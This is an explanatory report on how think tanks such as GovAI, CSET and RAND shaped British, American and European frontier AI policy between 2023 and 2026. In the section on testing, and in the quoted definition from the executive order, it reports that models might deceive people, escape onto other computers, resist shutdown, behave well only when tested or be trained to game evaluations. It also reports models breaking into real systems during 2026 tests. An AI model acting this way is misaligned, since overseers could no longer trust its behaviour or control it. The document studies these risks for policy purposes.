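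GovAI's claims are still credible. Memos to officials are usually private, and Hogarth wrote his reports partly to attract recruits, so he had more reason to mention well-known machine-learning researchers than people who helped with drafting. GovAI also names one scholar, Ben Clifford, who worked with officials. Nobody outside the government can tell whether the memos changed a decision.

By the end of October, the taskforce had agreements with groups that test models, such as ARC Evals (part of the Alignment Research Center), Apollo Research and RAND, and with security firms such as Trail of Bits. GovAI, by contrast, studies rules and institutions. The government wanted to measure what models could do before it decided on any rules, so it publicly relied more on testers than on experts in regulation.

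GovAI and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience worked together on some of their advice. Jess Whittlestone, who worked on AI at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, was first author of a response to the government's review of computing power, and GovAI counts that response among its outputs. She and Nikhil Mulani also proposed on GovAI's website that developers of large models share information about them with the UK government. After the summit, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience warned ministers that moving too slowly also carried considerable risks, including the risk that other countries would set the terms of regulation.

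### Jade Leung

Jade Leung is GovAI's clearest link to the British government. She completed an Oxford doctorate in 2019 on how societies have governed new technologies and what that implies for AI, and worked at GovAI in its early years. She then led OpenAI's work on the governance of artificial general intelligence. In 2023 she co-wrote *Frontier AI Regulation* with Markus Anderljung of GovAI and others.

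The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) announced her recruitment in its second progress report, published two days before the summit. Hogarth introduced her to readers as a recruit from OpenAI and recommended her doctoral thesis, but did not mention GovAI. The AI Safety Institute later said that she had "already created enormous value". She became its chief technology officer in May 2024. The government press release *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* also gives her title as the prime minister's AI adviser.

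It is hard to say how much credit GovAI deserves for this. It helped train her, and she did some of her early work there on questions that the government would later need to answer. But the government recruited her from OpenAI several years later, and Hogarth, who was competing with AI companies for staff, probably valued her experience there at least as much as her work at GovAI.

### Who else moved the government?

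Ritchie and colleagues emphasise the roles of ChatGPT, the open letters about AI risk, the company heads and Sunak himself in the decisions of May and June 2023. They give their own organisation no role in those decisions, although they had a strong incentive to give it a prominent one.

Sunak had extensive connections in Silicon Valley and needed a source of economic growth. He also saw a role for Britain outside the European Union, and said he wanted the country to be the "geographical home of global AI safety regulation". A House of Lords committee had already proposed an AI summit in 2018, to be held in London by the end of 2019, but it had the ethical use of AI in mind and thought fears of superintelligent machines were distracting people from more mundane problems.

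The company heads had a large influence. They discussed existential risk with Sunak in May and argued that Britain could lead an international summit. In June several companies promised the taskforce early and deeper access to their models, which it needed to test them before release. The arrangement also suited the companies because it was voluntary.

Matt Clifford, an investor who appears to be unrelated to GovAI's Ben Clifford, linked much of the government's work on AI. He co-founded Entrepreneur First, which backs technology startups, and chaired ARIA, the government's agency for high-risk research. In 2023 he was also one of Sunak's two representatives for the summit and vice-chair of the taskforce's advisory board. The Labour government that took office in 2024 asked him to write its plan for using AI in the economy.

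Hogarth wrote that Rajkumar, the lone researcher, had "materially influenced" many of the government's efforts on AI safety, and the two began hiring for the taskforce together in July. By then, the AI Council, a committee of independent experts that had advised ministers since 2019, had met for the last time, on 21 June 2023.

The summit and the institute would probably have happened without GovAI. Its help made more difference once the government had decided to hold the summit, because a small team had about four months to prepare an international event and GovAI could supply people who already knew the subject. The AI policy community may deserve more credit than any one group in it. By 2023 it had spent years developing the view that governments should pay special attention to the most capable models, and Sunak's officials adopted the idea and the word "frontier".

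### Had effective altruists captured British policy?

On 14 September 2023, a week after the taskforce named its first advisers and partners, Politico published Laurie Clarke's *How Silicon Valley doomers are shaping Rishi Sunak's AI plans*. Others made similar criticisms in the weeks before the summit. The Citizens, a campaign group, called the taskforce "riddled with conflicts of interest" in its report *Cronyism AI Summit Edition 1* (2023) and said that several taskforce members were adherents of effective altruism.

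Byline Times (2023) focused on Paul Christiano, the founder of the Alignment Research Center and a member of the taskforce's advisory board. He had been a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy. When Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, Christiano worked at OpenAI and lived with Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky. By 2023 Karnofsky was advising the Alignment Research Center, whose testing team was one of the taskforce's partners. Byline Times asked the science department whether Christiano still had a financial interest in OpenAI and got no response.

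These connections went beyond one person. Open Philanthropy had funded GovAI and at least three of the 11 partners (ARC Evals, the Center for AI Safety and RAND) or their parent organisations.

The government defended itself mainly by pointing to its procedures. Hogarth had written in the first progress report that all appointments would follow the department's normal policy on conflicts of interest, and that the taskforce was subject to the usual Treasury spending controls. But the department said nothing about Christiano, so outsiders could not check how it had applied the policy to him.

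The taskforce's membership is weaker evidence for the critics' view than its partnerships are. Three of the seven initial advisory board members came from national security, including the director of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. Another was a family doctor who had led the Royal College of General Practitioners. In October the taskforce recruited Rumman Chowdhury, an expert on the social harms of AI who had led Twitter's work on machine learning ethics. Its researchers prepared demonstrations for the summit on misuse, societal harm, loss of human control and unpredictable progress.

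Other commentators were more favourable. In *Rishi Sunak's AI summit is a bold gamble*, written for the Institute for Government, a think tank, Gill acknowledged criticism of the summit's narrow guest list and "doom-laden focus" but credited Sunak with trying to lead. Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher who has long dismissed fears of extinction, hoped the new institute would bring "hard data" to a field full of wild speculation. Civil society groups, however, protested that the summit neglected harms AI was already causing.

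People worried about existential risk had unusually good access to the government in 2023, and they influenced which dangers it studied and whom it asked to study them, but "capture" is too strong a word for this. Many of them wanted binding rules for AI companies, and Sunak refused to introduce any. His policy of voluntary testing with no new law was at least as close to the companies' wishes as to theirs.

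### A new name, and still no law

Labour won the July 2024 election after promising "binding regulation" for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. The new government repeated the commitment in its first King's Speech but did not introduce a bill. Ritchie and colleagues suggest the government feared losing investment, especially from the United States.

On 14 February 2025 the government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. President Trump had returned to office the month before, and some American conservatives had come to dislike the phrase "AI safety". Ritchie and colleagues think the government may have changed the name to match Washington's language more closely, and say the institute's basic objectives stayed the same.

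The institute's standing has grown since then. In *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy*, Cavanaugh and Singer (2026) report that the institute was the only body outside the United States to get early access to Anthropic's Mythos models in 2026. They published their advice the week Andy Burnham became prime minister, when Cavanaugh was a GovAI summer fellow.

But the institute still depends on the companies' cooperation. *Guardrails for growth*, a November 2026 report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in Britain's protection against AI risks. The gaps include having no legal power to get access to models, no mandatory reporting of incidents, and no power to stop a dangerous system.

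In October the government proposed a clause for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems, according to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026). That would fill part of the gap if Parliament passes it. But *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that the government wants international agreement on safeguards before it introduces a dedicated AI law, and hopes to use its G20 presidency in 2027 to get it. In December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, told the BBC that a British AI law could cut the country off from the newest models, according to *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'* (Constantin, 2026).

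Ritchie and colleagues had considered this objection in 2025. They accepted that companies might leave a market as small as Britain's if it imposed requirements they did not already meet. They therefore proposed a regulator that would hold the largest developers to broad duties on safety, cybersecurity and openness, based on the companies' existing promises and the European Union's rules. The proposal would cost companies little if they kept those promises. It would also add less protection than a stricter law, except against a company that broke its promises.

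GovAI spent $11.9 million in 2025, about three times as much as in 2023, and ended the year with 40 full-time staff. It moved from Oxford to central London in April 2025 and still lends people to the science department. GovAI says that Anderljung, its director of policy and research, once worked on loan at the Cabinet Office, but it does not say when.

In November 2025 GovAI held an event to mark two years since Bletchley. Leung spoke, as did the minister for AI, a former adviser to the prime minister, and Rajkumar, who by then worked on international policy for Anthropic. Few think tanks could have assembled that group, but GovAI's access has not yet led to the regulator its staff proposed. Much of the growth it planned for 2026 was in Washington, where it was setting up a second office.

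## What did the 2023 papers on frontier AI propose, and how much was ready beforehand?

From March to October 2023, people at GovAI, CSET, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and several AI companies published a run of papers on what to do about the most capable AI models. GovAI says its team had seen how important general-purpose AI could become nearly a decade earlier. The papers' author lists, acknowledgements and references give some idea of how much of the work these groups had done before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The main papers were:

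- March: Markus Anderljung and Julian Hazell of GovAI asked when society should restrict what AI models can do, since nearly every limit on misuse also blocks some good uses.
- May: Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, surveyed experts on what the leading AI companies should do to reduce risk.
- May: Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, explained how developers could test models for dangerous abilities.
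- 6 July: Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, set out ways to regulate the most capable models, including licences.
- July: Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, described four international bodies that could help to govern AI.
- 20 July: CNAS (2023) advised the US government to develop technical thresholds for identifying models that could endanger public safety.
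- August: Janjeva, Mulani and colleagues (2023), in *Strengthening Resilience to AI Risk*, gave British policymakers a guide to the risks and to possible responses.
- September: Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, argued that some future models would be too dangerous to publish for anyone to download.
- October: Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed that cloud companies check who their largest customers are.
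- 26 October: Helen Toner and Tim Fist, in CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier*, examined the choices that regulators would face.

### Testing for dangerous abilities

Shevlane and colleagues wanted developers to find out whether a new model could cause extreme harm and whether it would tend to do so. Their examples of extreme harm were tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. They listed nine dangerous abilities, including finding and exploiting software flaws, deceiving people, helping to build weapons, and escaping to run on other computers. Some tests already existed. Google DeepMind was working on a game in which a model tries to get an unsuspecting person to say a particular word.

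A model's tendencies are harder to test than its abilities. A model's statement that it doesn't mind being shut down is poor evidence of how it would act if it could prevent the shutdown. A model that can tell when it is being tested might behave well only then. Shevlane and colleagues therefore wanted tests in many situations and, eventually, studies of the model's internal workings. As a cautious rule of thumb, they also suggested treating a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misused it or that it pursued the wrong goals.

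If a test gave worrying results, a developer might delay or pause training, build a smaller model, limit the release or tighten security. Developers would also report their test results to regulators and other outsiders.

The paper acknowledges that testing can miss things. GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers showed that prompting a model to reason step by step could greatly improve its answers. Developers might also train models to pass the tests, much as Volkswagen designed cars to pass emissions tests. Shevlane and colleagues also warned that the tests themselves could do harm, since a badly run test of whether a model could spread might let it spread. The 2026 incidents in which Anthropic's models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests were accidents of this general kind.

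Much of this work was under way before ChatGPT or very soon after it. In 2021 Jess Whittlestone and Jack Clark wrote about government monitoring of AI, and CSET tested how useful GPT-3 was for propaganda. In 2022 Toby Shevlane wrote about giving outsiders controlled access to models. In February 2023 researchers met online to discuss the May paper's subject, and Jade Leung, Anne le Roux and Steven Adler organised a one-day workshop on testing for dangerous capabilities. The Alignment Research Center tested GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude before their wider release. The May paper mainly added a common list of abilities to test for and a plan for using the results.

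### What 51 experts agreed on

Schuett and colleagues, all at GovAI, surveyed experts between 26 April and 8 May 2023 and published the results in May. Of the 92 experts they invited, 51 responded. The survey listed 50 things that "AGI labs" should do. The term covered companies that want to build artificial general intelligence, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, as well as Microsoft and Meta.

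On average, 85.2 per cent of respondents agreed with each statement and only 4.6 per cent disagreed. Seven practices had 98 per cent agreement, or all but one of the 51 respondents. They included assessing risks before release, testing for dangerous capabilities, paying outsiders to audit models, and red teaming, in which people try to make a model misbehave. The least popular idea was that companies should notify each other before releasing powerful models. The idea that drew the most disagreement, at 16.2 per cent, was that companies should not release models much more capable than any existing one.

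The wording made the statements easy to agree with. One says that companies should commission third-party audits before deploying powerful models, but not who should do them, how much access the auditors should have or what should happen if a model fails. Schuett and colleagues accepted that the abstract wording had probably raised agreement, and called this "a feature, not a bug", because others could work out the details of popular practices later. They did not ask respondents to give their reasons or say how soon companies should act.

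The sample is a bigger problem. Schuett and colleagues chose people with a record in AGI safety and governance, and acknowledged that they had probably favoured people they knew. About half of the respondents worked at AI companies. Of the 33 who agreed to be named, 11 were at Google DeepMind and two were at Open Philanthropy. At least 12 of the 33 co-wrote one or more of the other papers listed above. The survey is good evidence that people in this small field agreed with each other by the spring of 2023, but not of what aviation safety engineers or AI researchers in general thought, or of whether the practices work.

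There were also hints of disagreement between companies and others. Company respondents rated the 50 statements 1.54 on average, on a scale from −2 to 2, compared with 1.36 for civil society and 1.16 for academics. But company respondents averaged 0.5 on telling a government before releasing a powerful model, while academics averaged 1.5. The groups were too small for this difference to be statistically significant.

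Schuett and colleagues' survey was new, but most of its content already existed. They took the statements from what companies were already doing or planning, from earlier proposals and from conversations with colleagues. Drawing on these sources made the survey quick to produce and gave officials a usable list of options while they were still deciding what to ask of companies.

### The case for regulating frontier models

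Anderljung and colleagues defined frontier AI models as highly capable general-purpose models that could have abilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. They did not think any model in use in July 2023 had clearly reached that point, but they thought it prudent to assume the next generation might. They also gave three reasons why ordinary regulation would struggle with such models.

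First, dangerous abilities can appear without warning. As developers make models larger, overall performance improves smoothly, but a particular skill may improve suddenly. Some researchers had argued that these jumps are an illusion created by pass-or-fail scoring. Anderljung and colleagues replied that passing or failing is often what matters, as with whether a self-driving car crashes. A model can also gain abilities after its release, when users connect it to search engines and other tools.

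Second, developers cannot reliably stop people from misusing a deployed model. Users keep finding ways around safeguards, and the same request may be harmless or harmful depending on who makes it.

Third, models spread, since a leading model cost tens of millions of dollars to train but a copy cost far less to run. In February 2023 Meta shared a language model called LLaMA with approved researchers, and within a week people had posted it on public websites. In March a Stanford team used LLaMA to build an imitation of ChatGPT for less than $600, though later research found that imitations built this way didn't match the larger model's abilities.

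Anderljung and colleagues concluded that rules for particular uses, such as policing or power stations, were valuable but insufficient. They wanted rules that also applied while a company was developing a model. Their minimum standards were risk assessment, scrutiny by outside experts, release decisions that depended on the assessed risk, and continued monitoring after release. They illustrated the third of these with examples:

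| Assessed risk | Example | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| No severe risk | A chatbot that answers elementary-school biology questions | Release without extra limits |
| None found, but much uncertainty | An assistant that can summarise scientific literature as well as a person | Monitor closely, perhaps for 12 months |
| Severe, with some safe uses | An assistant that helps to create vaccines but could also help someone evade them | Check users' identities and restrict uses |
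| Severe | An assistant that can design a pandemic virus and order its manufacture | Keep it secure, don't release it and consider deleting it |

To enforce the standards, regulators would first need information, which governments could get by requiring companies to report on their models, ordering audits and protecting whistleblowers. A regulator could then fine companies that broke the rules. The strongest option was a licence, which a company would need before releasing a frontier model and perhaps before developing one. Anderljung and colleagues compared this with the rules for new drugs and experimental aircraft. They quoted Jason Matheny of RAND, who had also called for licensing, but they thought licences could be an excessive burden for the systems of 2023. Licensing would be justified only if there was evidence of possible large-scale harm and weaker measures seemed inadequate.

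### Where would the rules begin?

A regulator has to know which models the rules cover before a company trains them. One option was to count the calculations used in training and set a threshold of 10^26, about 320 times the number used to train GPT-3. Anderljung and colleagues estimated that the computing alone would cost around $100 million or more, so a company that crossed the threshold could probably afford to comply.

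The computing threshold has two weaknesses, which they acknowledged. Better algorithms get more capability out of the same amount of computing, so new models below the threshold become more capable every year. A developer could also publish a model just below the threshold, and somebody else could train it further. They suggested lowering the threshold over time and placing some limits on publishing models close to it. They were not yet confident in any precise legal definition, and some of them preferred one based on new capabilities instead of danger.

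The paper lists other drawbacks at length. Regulation could slow useful innovation, including safety research, or drive companies abroad. Licences could concentrate power in the few companies that held them, and governments could abuse their new authority. Companies would know more than their regulators and might steer them. To limit this influence, the paper suggests waiting periods before regulators can take jobs in the industry, and rules that take a wide range of interests into account.

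"Frontier AI Regulation" draws much of its background from older work, including Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe's 2019 article on accidents, misuse and the structural effects of AI, CSET's study of GPT-3, and several papers from 2019 to 2022 on how to release models safely. Its regulatory plan was newer, as was some of its best evidence, including the spread of LLaMA. When ChatGPT appeared, GovAI had staff and contacts who could bring together 24 authors and publish a detailed plan seven months later, but it had no draft law ready.

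Even then the plan was not ready to enact. Toner and Fist wrote in October that none of the proposals was yet "shovel-ready", and that some raised more questions than they answered. Their assessment came out of workshops that CSET and CNAS had held over the summer. Both had contributed to *Frontier AI Regulation*, Fist as a co-author and Toner by commenting on it.

### Should developers publish their models?

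Seger and colleagues examined the risks of open-sourcing AI models. Open-sourcing a model usually means publishing its design and its parameters, also called weights, so that anybody can run or change it. The practice comes from ordinary software, where publishing the code lets many people find and fix flaws. Seger and colleagues agreed that openness had done far more good than harm so far, in AI as well as in software, but argued that the balance would change for some highly capable models.

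One reason they gave was that anyone who has the weights can remove a model's safeguards or train it to do new and dangerous things. Another was that flaws in a model are harder to find and repair than flaws in ordinary code. They added that a developer can publish a corrected version but cannot take back the copies people have already downloaded, and criminals have no reason to switch.

Seger and colleagues therefore wanted developers to assess the risks before publishing a highly capable model, including how others might modify it. Developers could get some of the benefits of openness in other ways, such as by releasing a model in stages or giving researchers and auditors special access. They also said governments should enforce safety measures through licences, liability or fines when the stakes were high enough.

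Supporters of open models objected that restrictions slow innovation, prevent outsiders from checking models and leave AI's future to a few companies. Meta published Llama 2 in July 2023, and groups such as EleutherAI and Hugging Face also supported open release. In 2024 Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued that open models should be judged by how much risk they add to that from closed models and existing tools such as web search. They found that most studies of misuse had not measured this. Their argument is strong, and *Frontier AI Regulation* had used the same principle, proposing that an ability count as dangerous only if it adds significantly to what people could do without the model. Seger and colleagues were mostly forecasting what future models would be like, so evidence about the models of 2023 could not settle whether they were right.

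This debate began well before ChatGPT. Irene Solaiman and others wrote about release strategies in 2019, after OpenAI delayed publishing the full version of GPT-2. Shevlane's work on controlled access supplied the main alternative. The 2023 paper applied these ideas to much more capable models and asked governments to get involved.

### Knowing who rents the computers

Egan and Heim were responding at least as much to a gap in the chip export controls as to ChatGPT. Chinese companies could still rent restricted chips through the cloud, and American cloud companies were not required to verify who those customers were.

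Egan and Heim modeled their scheme on the rule that banks must know their customers. A cloud company would add up the computing that each customer bought, which it already tracks for billing. Before a customer reached a threshold, the company would have to verify the customer's registration, directors and any owner with a stake of at least 25%. It would report high-risk customers to the Commerce Department. The first threshold would be about the amount of computing used to train GPT-4, so the scheme would affect only a handful of projects.

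They preferred this to a complete ban on Chinese use of American cloud services. A government cannot recall an exported chip, but a cloud company can cut off a customer at any time. A ban might also push Chinese customers towards other suppliers and so reduce American influence.

The history of banking gave them reasons for caution. American banks largely ignored their reporting duties from 1972 until 1985, when regulators fined the Bank of Boston $500,000 and reporting rose sharply. Customers then began splitting large transactions into amounts below the $10,000 reporting threshold. An AI developer could similarly split a project among several cloud companies, and antitrust law might stop those companies from sharing information about their customers. A cloud company also can't easily confirm what a customer is using the chips for without looking at private data.

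Egan and Heim proposed in 2023 that compute providers run know-your-customer checks, and they credited Microsoft, among others, with proposing the idea earlier. The idea of governing AI through hardware came from chip research that CSET and others published between 2019 and 2022. The 2023 paper added the practical details, including the compute threshold, the list of checks and the agency that would run the scheme.

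### International bodies and a guide for Britain

Ho and colleagues modelled each of their four institutions on existing ones:

| Proposed body | Purpose | Model | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Establish what scientists agree on | The UN's climate panel | Little research to draw on, and political pressure |
| Advanced AI Governance Organization | Set standards and perhaps check compliance | The International Atomic Energy Agency | Persuading countries to join and keeping up with the technology |
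| Frontier AI Collaborative | Give poorer countries access to advanced AI | Gavi, the vaccine alliance | The same systems could be misused |
| AI Safety Project | Bring researchers together to work on safety | CERN, the European physics laboratory | Getting access to companies' models |

Ho and colleagues offered these proposals as outlines for discussion and left open whether the world needed new bodies or could adapt existing ones. The closest existing equivalent to the proposed commission is the international scientific report that came out of the Bletchley summit. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the report, co-wrote the paper. The other proposals would require much more money or authority.

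Janjeva and colleagues wrote a guide for officials who had less time. It came from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and CETaS, a security research centre at the Alan Turing Institute. The guide sorts risks by whether they arise while developers design and train a system, when people first use it, or as it spreads through society. Its recommendations include collecting reports of AI incidents, labelling AI-generated images, and preventing autonomous AI agents from controlling the power supply or nuclear weapons. It also recommends that policymakers learn from people AI has already harmed.

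Whittlestone and Shahar Avin worked on both the guide and *Frontier AI Regulation*. In the guide, they and their co-authors recommended only that the government "explore" licensing, registration and liability, which was a realistic request to a government that did not want new laws. Some of the advice was older than ChatGPT. *Future Proof*, for example, had given the warning about nuclear weapons in 2021. The guide also notes that experts in 1972 were already worried about loss of control, political misuse and international competition.

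### Explaining the words

Many officials first needed to know what the new terms meant. Toner explained three of them in CSET's *What Are Generative AI, Large Language Models, and Foundation Models?*. Generative AI is any system whose main job is to produce content, such as text or pictures. A large language model works with language. A foundation model has broad abilities that developers can adapt to particular purposes, as OpenAI did when it turned GPT-3.5 into ChatGPT. The categories overlap, and Toner warned readers not to treat any of them as precise. She also disclosed that she sat on OpenAI's board.

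CSET's *Large Language Models (LLMs)* covered similar topics in plain English. *Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET)*, a page in the Digital Government Hub's online library, also lists a primer on four ways developers try to control what language models write. CSET wrote these explainers only once people wanted them, but it could write them quickly because its staff already understood the subject and had practice explaining it.

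In July 2023, CSET and Google DeepMind held an online roundtable on where AI was going. CSET's summary, *Skating to Where the Puck is Going*, names five likely extensions of language models: handling images and sound as well as text, using tools, reasoning and planning more deeply, keeping a memory, and working with other systems. All five are now common in leading models.

### Did the papers favour the companies that helped to write them?

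Employees of AI companies helped write three of the seven longer papers. The counts below include OpenAI contractors and Sara Hooker of Cohere For AI, a research lab attached to the company Cohere.

| Paper | Authors | Authors with ties to an AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Shevlane and colleagues on testing | 21 | 13 |
| Anderljung and colleagues on regulation | 24 | 9 |
| Ho and colleagues on international bodies | 11 | 5 |
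| Seger and colleagues on open models | 22 | 0 |
| Schuett and colleagues on best practices | 7 | 0 |
| Janjeva and colleagues on British policy | 5 | 0 |
| Egan and Heim on cloud customers | 2 | 0 |

*Frontier AI Regulation* had six lead authors, three of whom worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, which would have been well placed to get licences. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher thanked in the paper for his comments, replied within days that licensing would concentrate power in a few companies. The paper had already included this danger, and it stated that a listed author did not necessarily endorse every claim.

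The papers proposed to protect smaller companies mainly with a high threshold, and possibly with subsidies for new entrants. A university or start-up training a model with fewer than 10^26 calculations could be exempt. But a threshold does little for a company trying to catch up with the leaders, which is the kind of competitor an established company has most reason to fear.

Staff at AI companies knew things that outsiders did not. The paper on testing drew on work inside Google DeepMind and OpenAI and would have been much weaker without that work. The companies also had different interests, since limits on open models would have helped those that kept their models private but hurt Meta, one of the largest. No employee of an AI developer co-wrote the paper that made the case for those limits.

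The charge is therefore strongest against licensing, because a licence requirement can keep competitors out, and much weaker against testing and reporting, which mostly create work for the companies that already lead. Governments have also taken up testing and reporting most readily.

### What had become law or practice by 2026?

The leading AI companies and Britain's AI Security Institute now routinely test models for dangerous abilities. The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, has required such testing for the most powerful general-purpose models since August 2025. The EU presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, a tenth of the figure in *Frontier AI Regulation*.

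In the United States, Executive Order 14110 required companies to report training runs above 10^26 calculations. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung and Korinek, 2024), which shares its main title with the 2023 paper, called for stronger oversight and risk management to follow, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California has since adopted part of the same approach. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) advised the state to consider simulations, adversarial tests and historical comparisons as well as harms that had already happened. A state law in force since January 2026 uses the 10^26 threshold. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers.

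Neither the EU nor California requires a licence to develop or release a frontier model, and neither bans companies from publishing a powerful model's weights. Britain still has no law for frontier models and no general duty to report the incidents that Janjeva and colleagues wanted it to collect. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring cloud companies to verify their foreign customers, but it did not finalize the rule before President Biden left office.

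Independent audits have also been slow to develop. Almost everyone in the 2023 survey supported them, but Shevlane and colleagues warned that too few organisations could do them. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, an undated proposal from an American advocacy group, says that an independent private market for such checks still does not exist. It recommends that the government do the work until one develops.

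Researchers still disagree about whether governments should regulate the development of AI models, their uses, or both. *Frontier AI Regulation* assumed that governments should regulate both for powerful models. GovAI's researchers later studied how detailed the rules should be, and *From Principles to Rules* (2024) lists risk assessments and security measures as possible requirements. Carnegie Endowment (2025) found serious objections to regulating models and to regulating uses, and noted that rules on uses can be more burdensome. In the Hoover Institution paper *Regulating AI Development*, Koonin (2026) argues that governments can regulate the use of AI within their borders but have much less power over its development, because the competition is global.

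CSET has become more cautious about choosing one plan. In *AI Governance at the Frontier*, Narayanan, Ji and colleagues (2025) advised policymakers to examine the assumptions that different proposals share and to keep their options open. The 2023 papers depended on several such assumptions, including that only a few companies could afford to build the most capable models. Anderljung and colleagues had said that if millions of people could build them, governments would need to put more effort into regulating their use and defending against attacks.

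## How much did Washington and Brussels draw on these groups in 2023?

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, less than four months after *Frontier AI Regulation* came out. That autumn the Senate held closed meetings on AI, and the European Union negotiated the final text of its AI Act. At least one of RAND, CSET and GovAI had a part in each of these, or says it did. It is hard to tell how much difference they made, because think tanks advertise their influence and governments seldom say where their ideas came from.

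Attendance at a meeting is the weakest evidence that a government drew on a group's work, since organisers invite people for balance and can ignore everything they say. A citation shows that somebody found a paper useful, but perhaps only to defend a view they already held. Testimony to a legislature is somewhat better because it puts a dated request on the record, which anyone can compare with what the government did next.

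A think tank researcher who takes a government job can affect decisions directly, but the job alone doesn't show which decisions, or whose ideas the person brought. Even the Washington Examiner, in its critical article on Ben Buchanan's move from CSET to the White House, accepted that his ties did not mean CSET or its donors dictated his opinions. The best evidence of influence is text that a think tank wrote and a government adopted. The most serious such claim for 2023 concerns RAND and Executive Order 14110.

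### What section 4 of the order required

Section 4 dealt with safety and security. The text, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) in the Federal Register, gave the Commerce Department 90 days to make companies report on "dual-use foundation models". These are general-purpose models that could pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Developers had to tell the government:

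- what training they were doing or planning, and how they protected it
- who held the finished model's weights, and how they kept them secure
- how the model had done in red-team tests, including tests of whether it could help with biological weapons, find software flaws or copy itself

Section 4 set no standard that a model had to meet. A company with alarming results had to report them, but nothing in the section stopped it from releasing the model.

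Until the Commerce Department chose other limits, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters also had to report the location and computing power of any cluster in a single data centre capable of 10^20 operations per second. At full theoretical speed, such a cluster would reach 10^26 operations in about 12 days.

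The section included other measures that think tanks had written about. It directed the Commerce Department to propose a rule requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models. It also required a framework for screening purchases of synthetic DNA and a public consultation on models whose weights anyone can download.

One phrase matches more closely than these topics. The order's definition of a dangerous model includes one "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation". *Frontier AI Regulation* also lists evading human control through deception and obfuscation as an example of a dangerous ability. Officials are unlikely to have arrived at that wording by chance, but people at AI companies helped write the paper, so officials could have got the phrase from a company as easily as from GovAI.

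### RAND's drafts

Politico reported in December 2023 that RAND had played a large part in President Biden's executive order on AI. Senator Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Commerce Committee, summarised the report in a letter to RAND's president, Jason Matheny (on file with the Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). According to Cruz's summary, a senior information scientist at RAND (Jeff Alstott's title) and several colleagues gave the White House "substantial" written drafts and were particularly involved in section 4. Cruz added that Matheny had openly said, days before Biden signed the order, that RAND had helped to draft it.

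A RAND spokesperson described the work as initial recommendations for some provisions. RAND later told Fox News Digital that Matheny had "no role" in crafting the order. This is consistent with Politico's report, which was about his staff.

Cruz was hostile to the order. In his letter, he called it a plan to control speech and referred to NIST's "woke" safety standards. But RAND did not deny sending material to the White House, and the dispute is over how much it sent and how finished that material was. "Substantial drafts" and "initial recommendations" could describe the same documents. Without seeing them, outsiders can't tell which sentences of the order RAND wrote or how heavily officials edited them.

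RAND was in a good position to do this. Alstott had recently worked in the White House, where he held the same National Security Council title as Buchanan, who by 2023 was Biden's special adviser on AI. Alstott would have known what format officials needed and what each agency had the legal power to do.

### Does the order contain all six of Alstott's recommendations?

Cruz also wrote that the order "captures all six" of the recommendations a senior RAND official had given Congress. He was referring to *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (Alstott, 2023), Alstott's testimony to a Senate subcommittee on 19 September. In the letter, Cruz tells readers to compare the two documents but does not go through them himself.

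| Alstott's recommendation | What section 4 did | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Make owners report large clusters, secure them, and check who runs very large computations on them | Required reports on clusters; ordered a proposed rule on foreign cloud customers only | Partial |
| Make developers of models above 10^26 operations keep them secure | Made developers above the same threshold report their security measures | Partial |
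| Have independent assessors examine these models, and hold back unsafe ones | Made developers report their own test results; gave nobody power to hold a model back | Weak |
| Create a safe harbour where companies and government can share safety problems | Nothing equivalent | None |
| Make sellers of gene synthesis services and machines check their customers | Ordered a framework that includes customer screening | Close |
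| Require screening of synthetic genetic material, for example above 50 base pairs | Put sequence screening in the same framework, with no minimum length | Close |

Cruz was therefore wrong about all six, though all the subjects except the safe harbour do appear. Section 4 set up an advisory board on AI in critical infrastructure, and section 8 ordered a system for recording clinical errors caused by AI in healthcare, but neither protects an AI company that admits a problem with its model.

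Even where the order comes close to what Alstott wanted, it is weaker. He asked for legal requirements on gene synthesis, but the order only told agencies that fund life-science research to make their grantees buy from suppliers that followed the framework. A supplier with no such customers could ignore it. The difference probably reflects the limits of presidential power more than any disagreement with RAND, since a president can attach conditions to federal money but needs Congress to impose a new duty on every company.

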